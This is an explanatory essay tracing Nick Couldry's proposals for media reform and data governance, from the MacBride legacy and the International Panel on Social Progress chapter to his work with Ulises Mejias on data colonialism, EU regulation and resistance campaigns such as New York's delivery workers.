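# Nick Couldry's proposals for governing data and resisting Big Tech

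## Who Nick Couldry is, and his early proposals for media reform (to 2018)

Nick Couldry is a sociologist of media and culture and an emeritus professor at the London School of Economics (LSE). He worked as a lawyer and a musician before becoming an academic, and later headed the media departments at Goldsmiths and LSE, according to the British Academy's *Professor Nick Couldry FBA*. The Academy elected him a Fellow in 2025. Much of his research concerns the power of media institutions to shape what people take to be real, and who shares in that power.

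Outside his own field he is best known for his work with Ulises Mejias, a communication scholar at the State University of New York at Oswego. The two argue that large technology companies take data from human life much as colonial powers took land. They call the result data colonialism, a social order built on seizing human life, in the form of data, for the benefit of elites. Its central activity is data extraction, the continuous collection of data from people's lives by companies or states for their own profit or power. The comparison rests much more on what colonialism did than on how it looked. In their view, companies now treat a person's movements, messages and working hours as colonisers treated land and labour, as resources they could simply take and grow rich on. They do not claim that data collection repeats the physical violence of conquest. They made the argument in a 2018 article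 and then in the book *The Costs of Connection* (2019).

Couldry's proposals have changed as his view of the problem has changed. Up to 2018 he mostly wanted to reform media through wider access, public funding and a say for citizens in how the internet is run. Later, he and Mejias asked whether companies should be collecting so much data in the first place, and drew up a plan for resisting them. His latest proposals deal with social media and AI. Most of this work is joint, so it matters who is credited with each idea.

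### Voice

Couldry's early proposals grow out of *Why Voice Matters* (2010), which he wrote alone. He uses "voice" to mean the process of people giving an account of their own lives and the conditions they live under. He also treats voice as a value by which to judge institutions. The test is whether a way of organising work or government leaves room for people's accounts of themselves, and whether those accounts change any decisions.

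Couldry criticised neoliberalism, the doctrine that markets should be the reference point for organising social life. A society run on that doctrine can offer many chances to speak, such as phone-ins, comment threads and customer surveys, and still attach no weight to what people say. Couldry considers this a denial of voice.

People need material means to have a voice, including a language others understand, a channel, and somebody listening. Whoever owns and designs the channels therefore decides much of whose account counts. If a few companies or a ministry control the channels, everyone else's voice depends on their goodwill. This is a reason to want shared control of media, but it doesn't settle what shared control would look like in law. Couldry first answered that question in detail eight years later, as part of a team of seventeen.

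### The MacBride Report

That team saw itself as resuming an interrupted effort. In 1976 the general conference of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, ordered a review of the world's communication problems. A commission under the Irish statesman Seán MacBride published its report, *Many Voices, One World*, in 1980. The commission found that fifteen transnational corporations from five rich countries controlled most of international communications, and that news and programmes flowed almost entirely from North to South. It called for a New World Information and Communication Order, in which countries would adopt national communication policies and curb media concentration, poorer countries would build channels to one another, and the mass media would have a code of ethics.

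Very little of this happened. Clemencia Rodriguez, who coordinated the 2018 chapter with Couldry, and the media scholar Andrew Iliadis explain why in *MacBride +40* (2019), a journal issue from the World Association for Christian Communication. The United States left UNESCO, which lost a quarter of its funding as a result. Deregulation in the North let media companies merge. In the South, lenders such as the International Monetary Fund made privatisation a condition of new loans, dismantling national media policies.

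Washington said it objected to the MacBride proposals because they threatened press freedom. Rodriguez and Iliadis call this a smoke screen for corporate interests, but they seem to dismiss the concern too quickly. Several governments that backed the new order censored the press at home, and a "national communication policy" could help them do it. Such a policy could also serve democracy, as in Colombia, where a 1985 law set up a television watchdog with delegates from groups including universities, unions, parents' associations and the Catholic church. The MacBride proposals included no reliable way to get a policy like Colombia's without enabling censorship.

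The communication scholar Cees Hamelink criticized the proposals from the opposite direction, writing in 1982 that the measures, mainly legal ones, were "totally inadequate" against the power of the corporations concerned. Rodriguez and Iliadis searched the text and found "privacy" fifteen times but never "surveillance", an omission by the commissioners that looks serious today.

### The International Panel on Social Progress

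The next attempt came from academics. In January 2015 a group led by the Princeton philosopher Marc Fleurbaey and Olivier Bouin of the Collège d'études mondiales met in Paris to plan the International Panel on Social Progress. About 250 social scientists were to assess what they knew about making societies more just and publish it as a report. Couldry assembled the team for the chapter on media, with authors from Colombia, China, South Africa, Indonesia and elsewhere. One of the lead authors was the American legal theorist Julie Cohen, whose ideas on data Couldry and Mejias later took up.

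Couldry, Rodriguez and colleagues wrote *Media and Communications* (2017), which Cambridge University Press published in July 2018 as chapter 13 of the Panel's report. WACC's journal called it "the MacBride Report of our times". The chapter treats media as infrastructure, meaning the networks, platforms and institutions through which people communicate, and argues that more connection does not automatically mean progress.

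One of their case studies, of Heyang, a village of 3,670 people in eastern China, shows why. The village has broadband, and mobile phones are everywhere. But digital cable costs more than the old service did, so some poorer households have switched to satellite dishes and lost the local channels, including local news. A member of the village council runs more than a dozen chat groups on the messaging service WeChat, but they are mostly with officials and businesspeople from outside, and most villagers are in none of them.

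### The recommendations

The first recommendation is to change how the Social Progress Index, a set of indicators meant to supplement gross domestic product, measures communication. The index scored countries by counting mobile subscriptions and internet users and adding a press freedom score. Heyang would do well on the first two. Couldry and colleagues want the index to measure effective access, meaning whether people can produce content, find information and take part in public life through media. That would require comparing opportunities across language groups, income levels and degrees of disability. To achieve effective access, they want regulators to reserve a significant share of broadcast frequencies, budgets and research money for media that citizens make themselves.

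They also want governments and the United Nations to recognise four communication rights: to create content, to express oneself freely, to obtain knowledge and information, and to have privacy. These rights would go into national law, the Social Progress Index and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

On privacy, Couldry and his colleagues expect health care, welfare and banking to move online, and they argue that people should be able to use such services without commercial tracking. They ask lawmakers to protect citizens from surveillance and data extraction by companies and states, and to regulate algorithms used for marketing. They also say companies should "review and adjust" their business models. Their most original idea, which they mention only briefly, is that the protocols of Aboriginal communities in Australia are a forerunner of how societies should govern data. Under these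 protocols, a film-maker must get clearance from the community's custodians before recording, reproducing or archiving anything about the land or its people. This is an early hint of community control of data, in which the people the data comes from decide together what others may collect and why.

The team's thinking about data evidently changed as they wrote. The draft of *Media and Communications* that Couldry, Rodriguez and colleagues posted for public comment described social media as relying on a vast infrastructure of "data collection and data processing". The published chapter replaces this phrase with "data extraction", and its closing section now opens with a warning about an emerging logic of extraction and new forms of domination. The demands barely changed, since the draft already called for protection from data extraction and included nearly all of the ten-point action plan.

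On ownership, the authors propose treating media infrastructure as a common good, like roads or railways. Regulators would review the effects of recent privatisation and mergers, and public subsidy would support non-profit media outside the market. Unlike the draft, the published version names licence fees as a source of money and proposes a search for new ways to fund journalism. Sweden's subsidies for printed newspapers give the proposal some support, since they kept a range of local papers and political positions alive.

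Finally, they want the public to take part in decisions about the internet. Governments, companies and civil society would share seats on open governing bodies, and a new global body would monitor access, diversity and communication rights. Public money would pay for citizens to research and design their own platforms. The accompanying toolkit is a large grid that assigns tasks to five kinds of actor, from policy makers to ordinary citizens. It also covers media literacy, minority languages, free software and electronic waste.

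The toolkit's weak point is enforcement, because it relies on international organisations to sanction media and technology corporations. Yet it also criticises existing ones, such as the International Telecommunication Union and ICANN (which coordinates internet addresses), for keeping to technical matters and taking little input from civil society. Who would give an international body the power to punish Google, and why would the United States agree to it this time? Hamelink's 1982 objection still applies almost unchanged.

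### Free Basics in India

The chapter's two main success stories are both national. Pradip Thomas, a scholar based in Australia, wrote the Indian one, which concerns an app that Facebook launched in 2013 as Internet.org and later renamed Free Basics. The app gave smartphone users free access to a limited set of websites and services, and it worked on slow networks. It relied on zero-rating, in which a mobile operator exempts chosen services from the customer's data allowance. Critics said this broke network neutrality, the principle that providers should treat all internet traffic alike, and would leave millions of newcomers with Facebook's selection instead of the internet.

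Facebook had powerful supporters in India. Prime Minister Narendra Modi met Mark Zuckerberg in California in September 2015, when India was already the company's second-largest market, with 125 million users. But a campaign called Save the Internet got huge numbers of people to petition the telecoms regulator, which in February 2016 prohibited operators from charging different prices for data according to content. Facebook withdrew Free Basics from India within days, and in 2018 the government wrote non-discrimination into internet providers' licences.

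Defenders of the scheme had a serious argument that some internet is better than none for a person who can't pay. The argument became less pressing in India after a new operator, Reliance Jio, set off a price war in late 2016 that the campaigners could not have counted on, and mobile data became very cheap.

Thomas puts their success down to a longer history of organising, including the movement that won India's Right to Information Act in 2005. It probably also helped that they wanted one pricing practice banned and that the regulator had clear legal authority to ban it. Many of the same groups fought Aadhaar, the state's biometric identity system, with much more mixed results. In 2018 the Supreme Court upheld its use for welfare payments but restricted its use by private companies. The ruling on Free Basics also didn't limit what data Facebook could collect from the Indians who already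 used it.

### Brazil's Marco Civil

Brazil went further and passed a general law, the Marco Civil da Internet, or civil rights framework for the internet. In the chapter, the Colombian scholar Omar Rincón presents it as the most progressive framework of its time. It protects network neutrality, privacy and free expression, treats internet access as essential to democracy, and encourages citizens to make content as well as consume it. Citizens helped shape the text through online and offline consultations. Global platform companies opposed parts of it, and internet corporations successfully lobbied to remove a requirement to store Brazilian data in Brazil.

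Consultation on the Marco Civil began in 2009, and President Dilma Rousseff signed it on 23 April 2014, the opening day of NETmundial, an international conference that Brazil hosted after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance. Rincón reverses this order by describing the law as a result of the conference. The long consultation makes the law a better example for Couldry's purposes, but a less convenient one, because participation on that scale took about five years. The law's guarantee of neutrality was also weaker in practice than India's, since Brazilian operators kept selling plans with free WhatsApp.

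Rincón's account leaves out Article 19, the clause that has since caused the most trouble. Under it, a platform was generally liable for its users' posts only if it disobeyed a court order to remove them. The drafters meant this to protect speech, since a company that fears lawsuits will delete too much. In June 2025 Brazil's Supreme Court ruled by eight votes to three that the article was partly unconstitutional because it did not protect people's basic rights enough. Platforms can now be liable for much illegal content if they ignore a private notice, and for systemic failure to act against the gravest kinds, such as incitement to terrorism. The court-order rule still applies to defamation and similar offences.

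The judges therefore left the law in force but changed one of its central compromises. They faced a conflict that also appears in the 2018 recommendations. Couldry and colleagues want media free of censorship, but they also want the Social Progress Index to count the absence of hate speech as progress. They do not say who should decide when these aims conflict.

### What the critics found missing

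Sasha Costanza-Chock, a scholar of design and social movements, made a related point in WACC's *Towards an intersectional analysis of media, communication and social progress*, a response first given at two conferences in 2017. Costanza-Chock admired the chapter but found that it hardly discussed online hate and harassment. The word "misogyny" appeared once and "racism" never. Costanza-Chock wanted the action plan and toolkit to cover such threats and responses to them. The objection still applies to the published version, which mentions rising online abuse and hate speech but includes no specific measure against either in its toolkit.

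Costanza-Chock's broader complaint was that the authors avoided naming white supremacy, patriarchy, capitalism and settler colonialism as obstacles to progress. This affects measurement as well as tone. A newsroom that tracks only gender might report progress after hiring more white women, and miss that it had been firing men of colour. Costanza-Chock therefore proposed a Media Equity Index to record who owns media, who works in them, who makes the content, who gets to speak and who gets listened to, with race and gender counted together. The proposal is more concrete than much of the toolkit, but Costanza-Chock leaves open whether a newspaper should match its readers, its region or the whole population.

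Other responses came from people closer to particular struggles. Anita Gurumurthy of the Indian organisation IT for Change, who had commented on an earlier draft, titled her response *Where is the 'struggle' in communications for social progress?* In *A Latin American response to the IPSP chapter on media and communication*, Gómez (2018) focused on access, network neutrality, media concentration and the power of internet service providers over free expression. In *Comments on the Report of the International Panel on Social Progress*, published in the journal *Economics and Philosophy*, Deane (2018) noted the chapter's very wide scope and its particular attention to citizen journalism and alternative media.

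The team published its own summary, *Media, Communication, and the Struggle for Social Progress* (Couldry, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018), in the same journal issue as the first three responses. The summary cites Costanza-Chock and Gurumurthy, but its ten-point plan is nearly the same as the one the team had posted for comment. The plan has no equity index and no measure against online abuse. It still includes protection from data extraction, as its sixth point.

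## From regulating data use to challenging data collection (2018–2023)

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in the European Union in May 2018, two months before the Panel's call for protection against data extraction appeared in print. The regulation treats protection in the processing of personal data as a fundamental right and obliges companies to tell people what they do with their data and why. Couldry and the Panel had asked for something much like this. A year later, though, Couldry and Mejias (2019) argued in *Making data colonialism liveable* that even the GDPR did not address the main problem. It regulated what companies do with data, while Couldry and Mejias had come to object to its continuous collection.

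### The case against continuous collection

The title borrows from the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who thought that a new economic system reshapes society to fit its needs, then provokes a counter-movement that makes life under it bearable. Couldry and Mejias expect the regulation of data to be a long struggle of this kind. They worry that companies will end up extracting as much as before under tidier rules.

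They see little value in private resistance. A person who deletes an app or leaves a platform changes almost nothing, because data extraction also runs through workplaces, deliveries, transport and government. One company behaving better than its rivals won't change much either. They want law that deals with the whole economy rather than adjustments to how social media sites rank posts.

They do credit the GDPR with changing the debate. A 2014 United Nations report on digital privacy dealt almost entirely with state surveillance. Its 2018 successor also covered companies and in effect urged governments to adopt something like the European law, but it never questioned corporate data collection as such.

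They object to the GDPR mainly because it relies on consent. A company that uses consent as its legal ground must explain what the data is for, ask people to agree, and stop if they change their minds. This works fairly well when the company wants to know something about the person it is asking. It fails when the company compares millions of people, finds a pattern, and applies it to anyone who fits. The company may never have asked the people it judges for consent, and the people it did ask could not have known who else their consent would affect.

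Couldry and Mejias go too far when they call consent the basic principle of the GDPR. It is one of six legal grounds for processing data, and companies also have duties that no customer can waive, including a duty to collect no more than their purpose requires. That duty limits collection on paper, but the company chooses the purpose. In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), the American legal scholar Salomé Viljoen notes that the GDPR doesn't outlaw the advertising business that drives most data collection. Viljoen also cites a report that Facebook brought face recognition back to Europe, after an earlier ban, by letting users opt in.

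In 2013 Julie Cohen, who later joined the Panel's team, proposed a stronger remedy called semantic discontinuity. Under this principle, the law should keep separate data sets from being combined to draw inferences people did not agree to. For example, a pharmacy's sales records would stay apart from a phone company's location records. Couldry and Mejias like the idea but doubt that it can become law, since companies collect data in order to combine it. A company might also avoid the rule by announcing that it plans to combine data sets and obtaining consent. Even a well-enforced rule would apply only after the data had been collected.

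So they challenge collection itself, arguing that continuous monitoring invades the space of the self, the basic integrity a person needs to be a self at all. They take from Hegel and the philosopher Enrique Dussel the idea that people become free through relations with others, and conclude that this space is social and needs social protection. They consider it irrelevant whether someone consented to the monitoring.

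They support this by comparing companies with the state. Most people accept that constant government surveillance makes citizens timid, and Couldry and Mejias see no reason why corporate surveillance should be different, particularly when companies may have to hand over what they know. Viljoen gives the example of the American immigration agency ICE, which bought access to phone location data from a broker called Venntel and used it to find and detain undocumented immigrants. The agency might have needed a warrant to get the same data directly from phone or app companies.

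This shows that corporate data collection can be dangerous, but it is weaker evidence that all continuous monitoring damages the self, and their argument depends on that broader claim. To support it, they rely on legal theory and philosophy, and they say little about how much harm a given amount of monitoring does, or to whom.

### Carl Schmitt on seizing land

The most unusual part of the 2019 article is its use of Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist who joined the Nazi Party in 1933 and regretted the end of the colonial order. In *The Nomos of the Earth* (1950), Schmitt argued that law begins with the seizure of land. In his view, some seizures follow existing international law, but others, including the European conquest of the Americas, destroy one legal order and found another, so the rules that make them lawful come afterwards. Schmitt thought the conquest was justified by what he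 saw as Europe's superior knowledge. He argued that a scientific survey of a territory gave the surveyors a true title to it, through what he called "effective occupation".

Couldry and Mejias use his account without sharing his sympathies. They argue that companies have occupied daily life much as colonial states occupied land, taking data first and leaving the law to catch up. Like those states, the companies justify the taking by claiming higher knowledge, saying that only big data can reveal how the world works. Regulators then debate the consequences without challenging the taking itself. Couldry and Mejias conclude that companies have no more right to hold the data they gather than a colonial state had to the land it occupied.

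This argument is persuasive as a warning that if everyone spends twenty years negotiating the terms of data collection, collection will look like a settled right by the end. But it doesn't work as a legal argument against collection. Schmitt described how force turns into law, and he approved. Anyone who accepts his theory has to conclude that the companies' occupation will become lawful if it lasts. To call it illegitimate, Couldry and Mejias need a standard from outside Schmitt. The one they have is the space of the self, and its strength doesn't depend on whether colonialism ever happened.

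The comparison is also strained because a farmer who loses her land can't farm it, while a person whose steps a company records can still walk. Couldry and Mejias could fairly reply that the walker loses a life without monitoring, but that reply too depends on the idea of the space of the self.

### One insurance premium, four remedies

To compare the remedies, suppose a health insurer buys the sleep and movement records of 100,000 consenting people from a maker of fitness trackers and matches them to its own claims records. It finds that people who are often awake between two and five in the morning cost it 20 per cent more. When a night nurse who has never owned a tracker applies for a policy and states her occupation, the insurer quotes her £720 instead of £600.

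| Remedy | What it would prevent | What would remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consent | Use of tracker records from people who refuse | The 100,000 agreed, so the nurse still pays £720 |
| Individual ownership | Use of the records without paying the people who wore the trackers | The wearers earn a little; the nurse earns nothing and pays £720 |
| Semantic discontinuity | Matching tracker records to claims records | The tracker company keeps recording, and the insurer can still search its own claims records |
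| A limit on collection | The continuous sleep and movement records | The insurer still has its claims records, with each customer's occupation |

Only the last two remedies would stop the insurer from finding the pattern this way. Even a limit on collection might not save the nurse her £120, because insurers can compare claims by occupation without any trackers. To protect her fully, a legislature would have to restrict what insurers may consider when setting prices. Since December 2012, for example, the European Union has barred insurers from charging men and women different premiums for the same cover.

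Limiting data collection prevents many kinds of misuse without anyone having to foresee them all. Lenders, employers and police can't misuse a record that doesn't exist, though this also means medical researchers can't use it.

### Should companies pay for data?

By 2019 the idea that people should own their data and sell it had become popular. The musician will.i.am argued for it in *The Economist*, and Andrew Yang put a property right in data into his campaign for the American presidency. The most careful version came from economists and computer scientists. Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018), in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, proposed that companies should treat data as the product of their users' work. The same team, which included Jaron Lanier and Glen Weyl, made the case to general readers in *Should we treat data as labor?*

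Lanier, Weyl and their colleagues start from everyday acts such as tagging a friend in a photo, reviewing a barbershop or telling Alexa to skip a song. These acts produce data that companies profit from, and users get a free service in return. The team thinks this is a bad bargain because a handful of companies do most of the buying, which economists call a monopsony. These companies can hold the price down, but as a result they get less and worse data than if they paid properly. Payment would encourage people to supply better data and give them an income if AI took their jobs. Since no single user can bargain with Google, the team proposes "data labor unions", which could call strikes and vouch for the quality of members' data. They also want the law to give users ownership of their data, and they suggest considering a minimum data wage.

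Couldry and Mejias briefly reject all such schemes. They write that paying for data risks making its collection legitimate. Anyone who argues about the price assumes that people's lives are there for companies to record. Ownership is also hard to apply to data whose value lies in comparison, since none of the 100,000 tracker wearers clearly owns the discovery about people who are awake at night.

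The reply is convincing against individual sales but less so against data unions, because a union can refuse to sell, which Couldry and Mejias don't discuss. Still, a union whose members live on data income would have a strong reason to want more of life recorded. Viljoen adds that payment encourages people to give up privacy, and that the big buyers know far more than the sellers about what data is worth and can design the market in their own favor. She is less convinced by the common objection that billions of tiny payments would be impractical, since online advertising exchanges already run auctions on that scale.

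### Viljoen's democratic alternative

Viljoen agrees that data is valuable for what it reveals about other people. She distinguishes the vertical relation between a person and the company collecting the data from the horizontal relations between that person and everyone who resembles them in a relevant way. Privacy law deals almost entirely with the vertical relation.

She illustrates this with Adam, a former gang member who regrets his past. He uploads photos of his tattoos to a social platform and labels them as gang signs, hoping they will help identify other members. A company uses the photos to build recognition software, and the police use the software to detain Ben, who has the same tattoo. Adam consented and approves of the result, so no legal right he might have over his own data would help Ben.

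So far this supports Couldry and Mejias, but Viljoen disagrees with them about what makes data collection wrong. She thinks recording people is wrong when it creates or deepens unjust relations between them. She imagines a homeowner, Alice, whose Amazon doorbell camera sends alerts to neighbours and the local police. It films Beatrice, who is white, and Cara, who is Black. Both might benefit from a safer street, but an alert is much more likely to lead to violence against Cara. A theory concerned only with each person's autonomy cannot easily explain why the two cases differ.

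Viljoen therefore wants democratic institutions to decide what data to collect, and for what purpose. Elsewhere, she says her approach allows claims about using data to govern as well as claims about keeping some behaviour out of data. Another of her examples is meters that record every use of water in a home, revealing when people wash, cook and brush their teeth. The records could help a town save water or help a company charge more at busy times. The principle in the 2019 article makes the meters suspect in both cases, whereas Viljoen's approach would let the public permit one use and forbid the other. She also warns that an individual right to refuse could cripple projects that depend on wide participation, such as contact tracing in a pandemic.

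Viljoen's rule looks more workable for water and epidemics. It is riskier for Alice's street, because most of the neighbours may like the camera and outvote Cara. Viljoen lists protecting minorities among the problems democratic control would have to solve. A firm limit on collection would protect Cara whether or not the neighbours agreed.

### Rules for health data

In 2019, Couldry and Mejias did not say which data collection would remain lawful. They admitted that their approach was "expansive" and cut across detailed debates in particular fields. A legislature would have to distinguish between heart monitors, smart meters and advertising trackers, which all collect data continuously. Couldry and Mejias did not say who should make these distinctions, or whether hospitals and governments would face the same limits as companies.

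They came closer to an answer when they wrote about health. Google had agreed in November 2019 to buy Fitbit, a maker of fitness trackers, for $2.1 billion. In December 2020 the two took their argument to the *Financial Times*. A passage quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Big Tech’s latest moves raise health privacy fears* urges readers to put "individual and social need above private profit", or risk inequalities that last for centuries. The practical detail is in an academic paper from the same month. There, Couldry and Mejías (2020), in *Health data and global power inequalities*, accept that medicine needs large collections of data and that the benefits could be huge. They propose three rules for self-tracking devices and apps:

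- Companies must disclose any transfer of data to a third party beyond what the device strictly needs to function.
- Employers and other powerful bodies may not require people to wear a tracker, or push them into it with strong incentives.
- Devices sold to improve health may gather very little data about location or social life.

For health data in general, they want limits on transferring and combining records. Companies often promise that records are anonymous, but another data set can be enough to identify the people in them. They would allow genomes to be stored only under special conditions, and they want doctors to keep control of medical records held on rented cloud servers. They also predict that privacy will become a premium product, with poorer patients stuck on the default settings.

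These rules are much more usable than the 2019 principle, and much milder. Only the third directly limits what a device may collect. The first relies on transparency, and the limits on combining records resemble Cohen's semantic discontinuity. Couldry and Mejías themselves doubt that such rules would be enough to stop the expansion of the health data business.

On 17 December 2020, the day their paper came out, the European Commission approved Google's purchase of Fitbit. A press release listed on Privacy International's *health data* page calls the decision "game-changing and disappointing". In return for approval, Google promised that for ten years it would store European users' Fitbit health data separately and keep it out of its advertising business. In effect, the Commission used merger law to impose semantic discontinuity on a single company. This showed that regulators could enforce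 a version of Cohen's idea, but it also bore out the 2019 complaint, because Fitbit went on collecting data.

### From law to organising

Alongside these legal arguments, Couldry and Mejias were looking for people who might force a change. *The Costs of Connection* (2019) closes with a chapter on decolonising data and a postscript, "Another Path Is Possible". The book contains no detailed programme, and its proposals are mainly about how people think. Couldry and Mejias argue that readers should stop accepting continuous data extraction as the only rational way to understand and run the world, and should look for alternatives in the many histories of people who have resisted colonial rule.

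In *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, a survey article on colonialism and data, Couldry and Mejias (2021) outline a programme for the Non-Aligned Technologies Movement, which they were setting up with their colleague Juan Ortiz Freuler. The name recalls the states that refused to side with either Washington or Moscow in the Cold War. The movement would reject both Silicon Valley's pursuit of profit and the Chinese Communist Party's pursuit of control. Its supporters would boycott extractive technologies and use alternatives, while local and national governments would refuse to buy Big Tech's products or accept them for free. Taxes and sanctions would pay for the damage, and public education would explain the dangers. The movement would also reclaim data, and the products made from it, on behalf of the people who generated it.

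Some of these proposals are hard to reconcile with the 2019 article. A boycott is many people deleting apps, although in an organised boycott they do it together. Reclaiming data means keeping it, so the movement evidently accepts that some collections will continue to exist under new control. Taxes on Big Tech are open to the same objection as payments to users, because a government that depends on the revenue has a reason to let extraction continue. Couldry and Mejias do recognise the danger that "technological sovereignty" can serve nationalist governments, and they name Russia and Iran.

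Their more lasting organisation was Tierra Común ("common ground"), a network on decolonising data that they set up with the scholar Paola Ricaurte at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2023 the network published *Resisting Data Colonialism* (Acevedo, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023), a free book that more than twenty members and allies wrote together over about a year of remote meetings. Couldry contributed the introduction and, with Gabriel Pereira, a chapter on the harms of data colonialism.

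The book centres on nine stories of resistance. They include campaigns against a Google data centre in Cerrillos, Chile, against surveillance in the Brazilian city of Recife, and against mining in the Mexican state of Chiapas. Others concern automatic licence plate readers in the American Midwest, scams on Brazilian platforms, and a domestic worker who finds jobs through cleaning apps. Several of these struggles are more about land or wages than data collection. That fits the network's view, which Ricaurte sets out in the closing call to action, that resisting data colonialism requires changing the social and economic relations behind it, not only laws or technology.

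The book's practical advice is in a list called "10 Ways to Resist Data Colonialism", with the tenth left for readers to fill in. Acevedo and colleagues advise readers to notice how companies turn their daily lives into data, protect themselves as far as they can, and support the communities that suffer most. They also call for reparations for harm, justice for data workers, attention to environmental costs, and strong laws against platform abuse and market concentration. In several items on collective control of data, they advise readers to treat data as a common good and promote other ways of governing it, with communities and countries developing their own models.

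This is community control of data, which is much closer to Viljoen's position than to the 2019 challenge to all continuous data collection. It suits a village or a workforce, whose members can meet and vote. It is harder to apply to the night nurse's case, because the data came from 100,000 strangers with trackers, the higher price falls on night workers who may never have worn one, and neither group has any way to meet.

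## The plan for resistance in Data Grab (2024)

*Data Grab* (Mejias and Couldry, 2024), written for general readers between June 2022 and June 2023, ends with a chapter called "A Playbook for Resistance", which contains the plan of action that *The Costs of Connection* lacked. One of the book's examples of how to fight back is Los Deliveristas Unidos ("united delivery workers"), a campaign by food couriers in New York. The couriers work alone, on jobs assigned by an app's algorithm, but they organised and won a minimum pay rate from the city.

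In 2019 they objected to continuous monitoring whatever its purpose. In *Data Grab* they instead accept that there are many good reasons to collect data, but oppose using it purely for profit "without social validation and public control". In an interview with Cristaldi (2024), *Decolonising data in the age of data colonialism*, Couldry similarly said that purely extractive uses should not be allowed, and that any data people do gather should serve social purposes within "socially endorsed limits". By this standard a town could keep its smart water meters if the public approved of them, which is roughly Viljoen's position, but someone would have to give that approval.

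Mejias and Couldry's playbook has three "plays". People can work within the system, against it or beyond it. Couldry credits this model to Latin American activists, and he wants people to pursue all three plays at once and coordinate what they do.

### Working within the system

This play calls for citizens to press for strong regulation and for technology workers to reform their companies from inside, with support from the rest of us. LSE's *Are we giving away too much online?* (2024), an interview with Couldry, mentions the growing number of unions at companies such as Google, Apple and Amazon, and Frances Haugen, who leaked Facebook's internal research on the harm its products did.

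Mejias and Couldry don't expect regulation to be enough. In spring 2024 they discussed European law with Anna D'Alton of the *LSE Review of Books*, repeating their complaint that the GDPR relies on consent. They also assessed two newer laws, the Digital Services Act, which sets duties for online platforms on matters such as illegal content and advertising, and the AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. They expected both to inconvenience the largest companies, but thought the aim was to make data and AI markets work more fairly, "which is very different" from challenging the growth of data extraction. A platform can label its advertisements, assess its risks and let auditors in, and still record as much about its users as before.

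Couldry and Mejias had made a related complaint in 2022, in *Interview with Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias by Teresa Numerico*. They said regulators had not taken up the idea of "seamful" data, which is much the same as Cohen's semantic discontinuity. Instead, they said, the European Union's new data laws encouraged data to flow as freely as possible between companies.

Their verdict is mostly right, but they leave out some exceptions. The Digital Services Act forbids platforms from targeting advertisements at children by profiling them, or at anyone by using sensitive data such as their religion or health. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned companies from building face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security cameras. This ban limits collection itself, as Couldry and Mejias had asked for in 2019, but it covers only one kind of data.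 Neither law bans the basic business of tracking people to sell their attention. Couldry repeated this point to Alves and Morato in *Interview with Nick Couldry* (2025), saying that even the best regulators avoid outlawing the platforms' business models.

The legal successes he cited to LSE were local. Seventeen American communities had banned their police from using facial recognition software. San Francisco passed the first such ban in 2019, forbidding city departments to use the technology or any information from it. The ban doesn't bind federal agencies or private shops, and companies can still collect photographs of San Franciscans. Portland, Oregon, went further in 2020 by also barring private businesses from using face recognition in places open to the public.

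Some of these bans have not fully stopped police from using the technology. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring police forces to run searches for them. New Orleans banned the technology in 2020 but in 2022 let its police use it again to investigate serious crimes.

A less famous part of San Francisco's law is closer to what Mejias and Couldry want. It required city departments to get approval from the elected Board of Supervisors for any new surveillance technology, which gave the public indirect control over what the city collected. In March 2024, two weeks before LSE published its interview, the city's voters loosened this rule to let the police try out new technology for a year before seeking approval. Public control worked as designed but led to more surveillance, so if social approval is the test, Mejias and Couldry need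 to say what happens when a majority approves of it.

### Working against the system

Couldry told Cristaldi that the next play is to directly challenge the injustices Big Tech causes to particular groups, for example when algorithms harm people of a certain race, gender or sexuality. According to Garcia-Arranz's (2025) review, *Data Grab* also includes boycotts and disobedience in this play. The examples in the LSE interview vary widely in scale. The cosmetics company Lush closed some of its social media accounts and accepted the lost sales. Some gig workers practise "account therapy", which involves getting an app's algorithm to treat them better. Even putting a phone down for a couple of hours "might be an act of defiance". That last suggestion is hard to reconcile with the authors' 2019 view that private resistance changes almost nothing, unless it is meant as practice for something larger.

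Los Deliveristas Unidos is a much better test. Couriers, mostly immigrants, formed the group in 2020 with help from a Brooklyn labour organisation, the Worker's Justice Project. They wanted decent pay, protection from robbery and bicycle theft, honest information about tips, somewhere to rest, and the right to use the toilets in the restaurants they collected from. In 2021 New York's city council passed laws on toilets and tips and ordered a study of couriers' pay. Two years later the city set its first minimum rate for couriers, $17.96 an hour.

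The rule lets an app pay couriers either $17.96 for every hour they are logged in, including time spent waiting for an order, or about 50 cents for each minute they spend delivering. A courier who spends 36 minutes of an hour delivering gets about $18 either way. The rate per minute is higher because an app could otherwise keep thousands of couriers waiting without pay.

Pix11's *Minimum Pay Will Increase for NYC Delivery Workers* reports that the major delivery apps sued, which delayed the rule. They said that the city's survey of couriers was flawed, that customers would pay more and order less, and that couriers would lose the freedom to log in whenever they liked. The courts sided with the city, which began applying the rate in December 2023, according to the National Law Review's *Final Phase of NYC Minimum Pay-Rate Increase for App-Based Delivery Workers*.

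Before that, the apps had paid an average of $5.39 an hour, according to New York City's *Mayor Adams Announces First Annual Increase In Minimum Pay Rate* (2024). The minimum then rose in stages and with inflation. It reached $22.13 in April 2026, as the city had announced that January in *Major Victory for NYC Delivery Workers* (2026).

These figures somewhat overstate the gain because they leave out tips. Uber Eats and DoorDash responded to the rule by asking customers for a tip only after checkout, and tips fell sharply. The city's totals are also inconsistent. In April 2024 the city said couriers were earning nearly $850 million a year more than before. A year later, New York City's *Mayor Adams Announces Full Minimum Pay Rate for App-Based Restaurant Delivery Workers* (2025) put the gain since 2023 at over $700 million for more than 60,000 workers. A total for sixteen months should not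 be smaller than the estimate for one year, so the first estimate was probably too high.

The app companies were partly right about the consequences. They added fees and restricted when couriers could log in, which cut the waiting time the companies had to pay for and left some couriers with fewer hours. But by the city's count, customers ordered more in early 2024 than a year earlier, so the predicted slump had not happened.

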